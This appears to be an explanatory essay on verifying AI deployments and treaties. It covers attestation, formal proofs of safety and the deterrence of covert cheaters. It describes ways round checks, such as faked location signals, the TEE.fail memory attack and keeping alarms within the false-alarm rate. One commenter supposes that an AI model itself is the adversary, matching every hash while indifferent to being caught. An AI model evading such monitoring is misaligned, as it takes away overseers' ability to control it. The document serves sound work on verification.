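No large AI company seems to offer anything like this. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Seven published quantitative safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to trace an answer back to the evaluation of the model that produced it. Only two published a central list showing which dated version each general model name currently referred to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through several versions of the underlying model. One person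 did the scoring and a co-author audited the evidence. They could examine only public information, so some companies may keep good internal records.

The hardware is mostly ready. *Beyond Training* estimates that, within two or three years, companies could adapt existing TEE services to comply with a rule requiring attested answers. Google sells confidential machines but doesn't offer TEE protection through its Gemini interface. In the meantime, a company could name the exact dated model version in each safety report and let customers request that version. Customers would have to trust the company to serve the version they requested, but they would at least know which model the report was supposed to describe.

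### Whether proofs can reach the physical world

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof can close much more of the gap. They want powerful AI systems to run only code that comes with a proof that it meets a specification, on hardware that won't run anything else. Finding such a proof may be extremely difficult, but checking one is easy, and they cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. An untrusted AI could write the proof, because the checker would reject an invalid one.

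They also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is safe against a sufficiently capable adversary. A computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful and hostile AI may find.

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal also covers physical devices. Chips would have sensors for temperature, radiation, movement and other signs of tampering, and would erase their keys if someone interfered with them. Because an attacker might hack a single camera, several sensors would observe the same thing and software would compare their readings. A chip could also contain a location module and stop working outside a permitted area. Tegmark and Omohundro present these as research problems, and acknowledge that an attacker could trigger the erasure to disable a device.

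Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not the world. His main example is the Perseverance rover. Engineers used a verification tool to show that certain internal bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed around 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

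Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof applies to the machine they have. Suppose a DNA synthesis machine comes with a proof that it can't make a dangerous virus. The buyer can check the proof but still has to find out whether the machine on the bench is the one the proof describes, with the same circuits and no hidden additions. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't even look at the machine running it. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

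In the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro answered that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He added that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws governing everyday phenomena. Another commenter accepted that a proof could show a program will never run two motors in opposite directions at once. But they doubted anyone could prove that a program would not trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server, because the proof would have to describe the rest of the internet. Omohundro then described the narrower goal of protecting particular infrastructure against specified attacks, such as the theft of cryptographic keys.

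There is much less disagreement about that narrower goal. AI systems have become much better at finding proofs, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected, and software with fewer bugs would strengthen almost every design discussed here. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is sceptical of the larger programme but broadly supports using AI to write verified software. The remaining dispute is whether a proof can also cover the connection between the software and the world.

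The cases mostly support Dickson on this. One could prove that the chip runs only when the location module reports a permitted place, but the satellite signals the module relies on are cheap to fake. Similarly, a proof that Intel's design resists every software attack would have remained valid during the TEE.fail attack, which read memory traffic through a device attached to the server. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a property can't be proved, some violation of it must exist. Their argument applies to a formal model of a machine, but an attacker can also exploit differences between the model and the machine.

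Attestation can provide evidence that a proof matches the system on the other end of a wire, so Dickson goes too far in saying that there is simply no way to know. That evidence depends on guarded hardware, however. A physical law can also support a strong conclusion about a chip's location, since even a dishonest operator can't make a reply travel faster than light. But this still requires an honest landmark, an accurate clock and a key that has stayed in its chip. A formal argument can reduce the number of things people have to inspect, but they would still have to inspect the landmark, the clock and the custody of the key.

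### Making cheating a bad bet

Cryptographers have a less demanding standard that avoids some of this dispute. They traditionally assumed that a dishonest party would either follow the rules while trying to learn secrets, or break them in any way. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added a party who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to get caught, which they think describes many businesses, politicians and diplomats. Against such a party, a system can make detection likely enough instead of making cheating impossible.

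The main example is a calculation on two parties' private data, such as finding which of two companies bid higher without revealing either bid. One party prepares a scrambled version of the calculation and could secretly make it dishonest. In the covert version, that party prepares ten copies. The other party picks nine at random, unscrambles them to check that they are honest, and uses the tenth. A single dishonest copy goes undetected only if it is the one left over, so the other party catches the cheater about nine times in ten. Protecting against a party who will do anything takes much more work.

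Aumann and Lindell call the minimum chance of detection the deterrence factor, ε. They define it relative to how often someone cheats, because a party who cheats in only 1 percent of runs can't be caught in more than 1 percent of them. If a strategy would succeed in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p.

How large ε has to be depends on what the cheater could gain and lose. Let G be the gain from cheating and F the penalty for getting caught. If a cheater keeps the gain even after getting caught, cheating is a bad bet when

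ε × F > G.

If the cheater loses the gain, the condition is easier to meet:

ε × F > (1 − ε) × G.

A $10 million penalty with a 90 percent chance of detection (ε) deters cheating for gains of up to $9 million if a caught cheater keeps the gain, and up to $90 million if the cheater forfeits it. Aumann and Lindell make a similar point about bank robbers, who are harder to deter if they can keep the money. A government that secretly trains a model may still have the model after inspectors find out, so a treaty should include a way to make it delete or surrender the weights.

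Cankaya argues that AI verification between rival states is feasible under the covert model, in which a cheater wants to avoid being caught. Such a state has to evade every layer of detection each time it cheats, because inspectors need to catch it only once. Aiming to detect cheating seems much better than trying to make a data centre impossible to misuse. The same reasoning should also apply to a neocloud that depends on Nvidia for its next shipment, or a press photographer who could lose their job. But the argument has several weaknesses.

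Deterrence is weak when a cheater needs to cheat only once. In Cankaya's example of a company that sets aside 100 GPUs for proofs, the verifier would check about one request in 1.6 million. Someone who wanted a single forbidden answer would face roughly those odds of being caught, so the penalty would have to be about 1.6 million times the gain to deter them.

False alarms are also a serious problem. Suppose one honest recheck in 1,000 fails because of a technical fault. An audit of 3,000 records would then produce an average of three alarms even if nobody cheated, and four or more about 35 percent of the time, so a cheater who caused one extra alarm could plausibly blame the equipment. A commenter on Cankaya's draft suggests that a cheater could keep the number of alarms within this normal range until inspectors learned to ignore them. Cankaya recommends measuring the usual rate of false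 alarms in advance and agreeing on a procedure for investigating each alarm until the parties can attribute it to a fault or to cheating. The draft doesn't specify that procedure, although deterrence depends on it.

Inspectors may also need to convince others that a party cheated. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) points out that the original covert model gave an honest party no way to prove that the other had cheated. Asharov and Orlandi had added such a proof in 2012. According to *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023), such proofs need not reveal the honest party's private data. An AI treaty would benefit from similar proofs, since other governments might refuse to impose sanctions on the word of a rival's inspectors.

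The threat of punishment may not deter some adversaries. Someone who uploads a poisoned model from a throwaway account can open another one the next day, and a government that expects a decisive military advantage may accept almost any penalty. Another commenter on Cankaya's draft describes a case where the people running an AI model follow the rules but the model itself is the adversary. Its traffic would match every hash, and the threat might not deter it because it may not care what happens after it is caught.

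Deterrence also works only where somebody is checking, so taps and random reruns do not deter work in an undeclared data centre.
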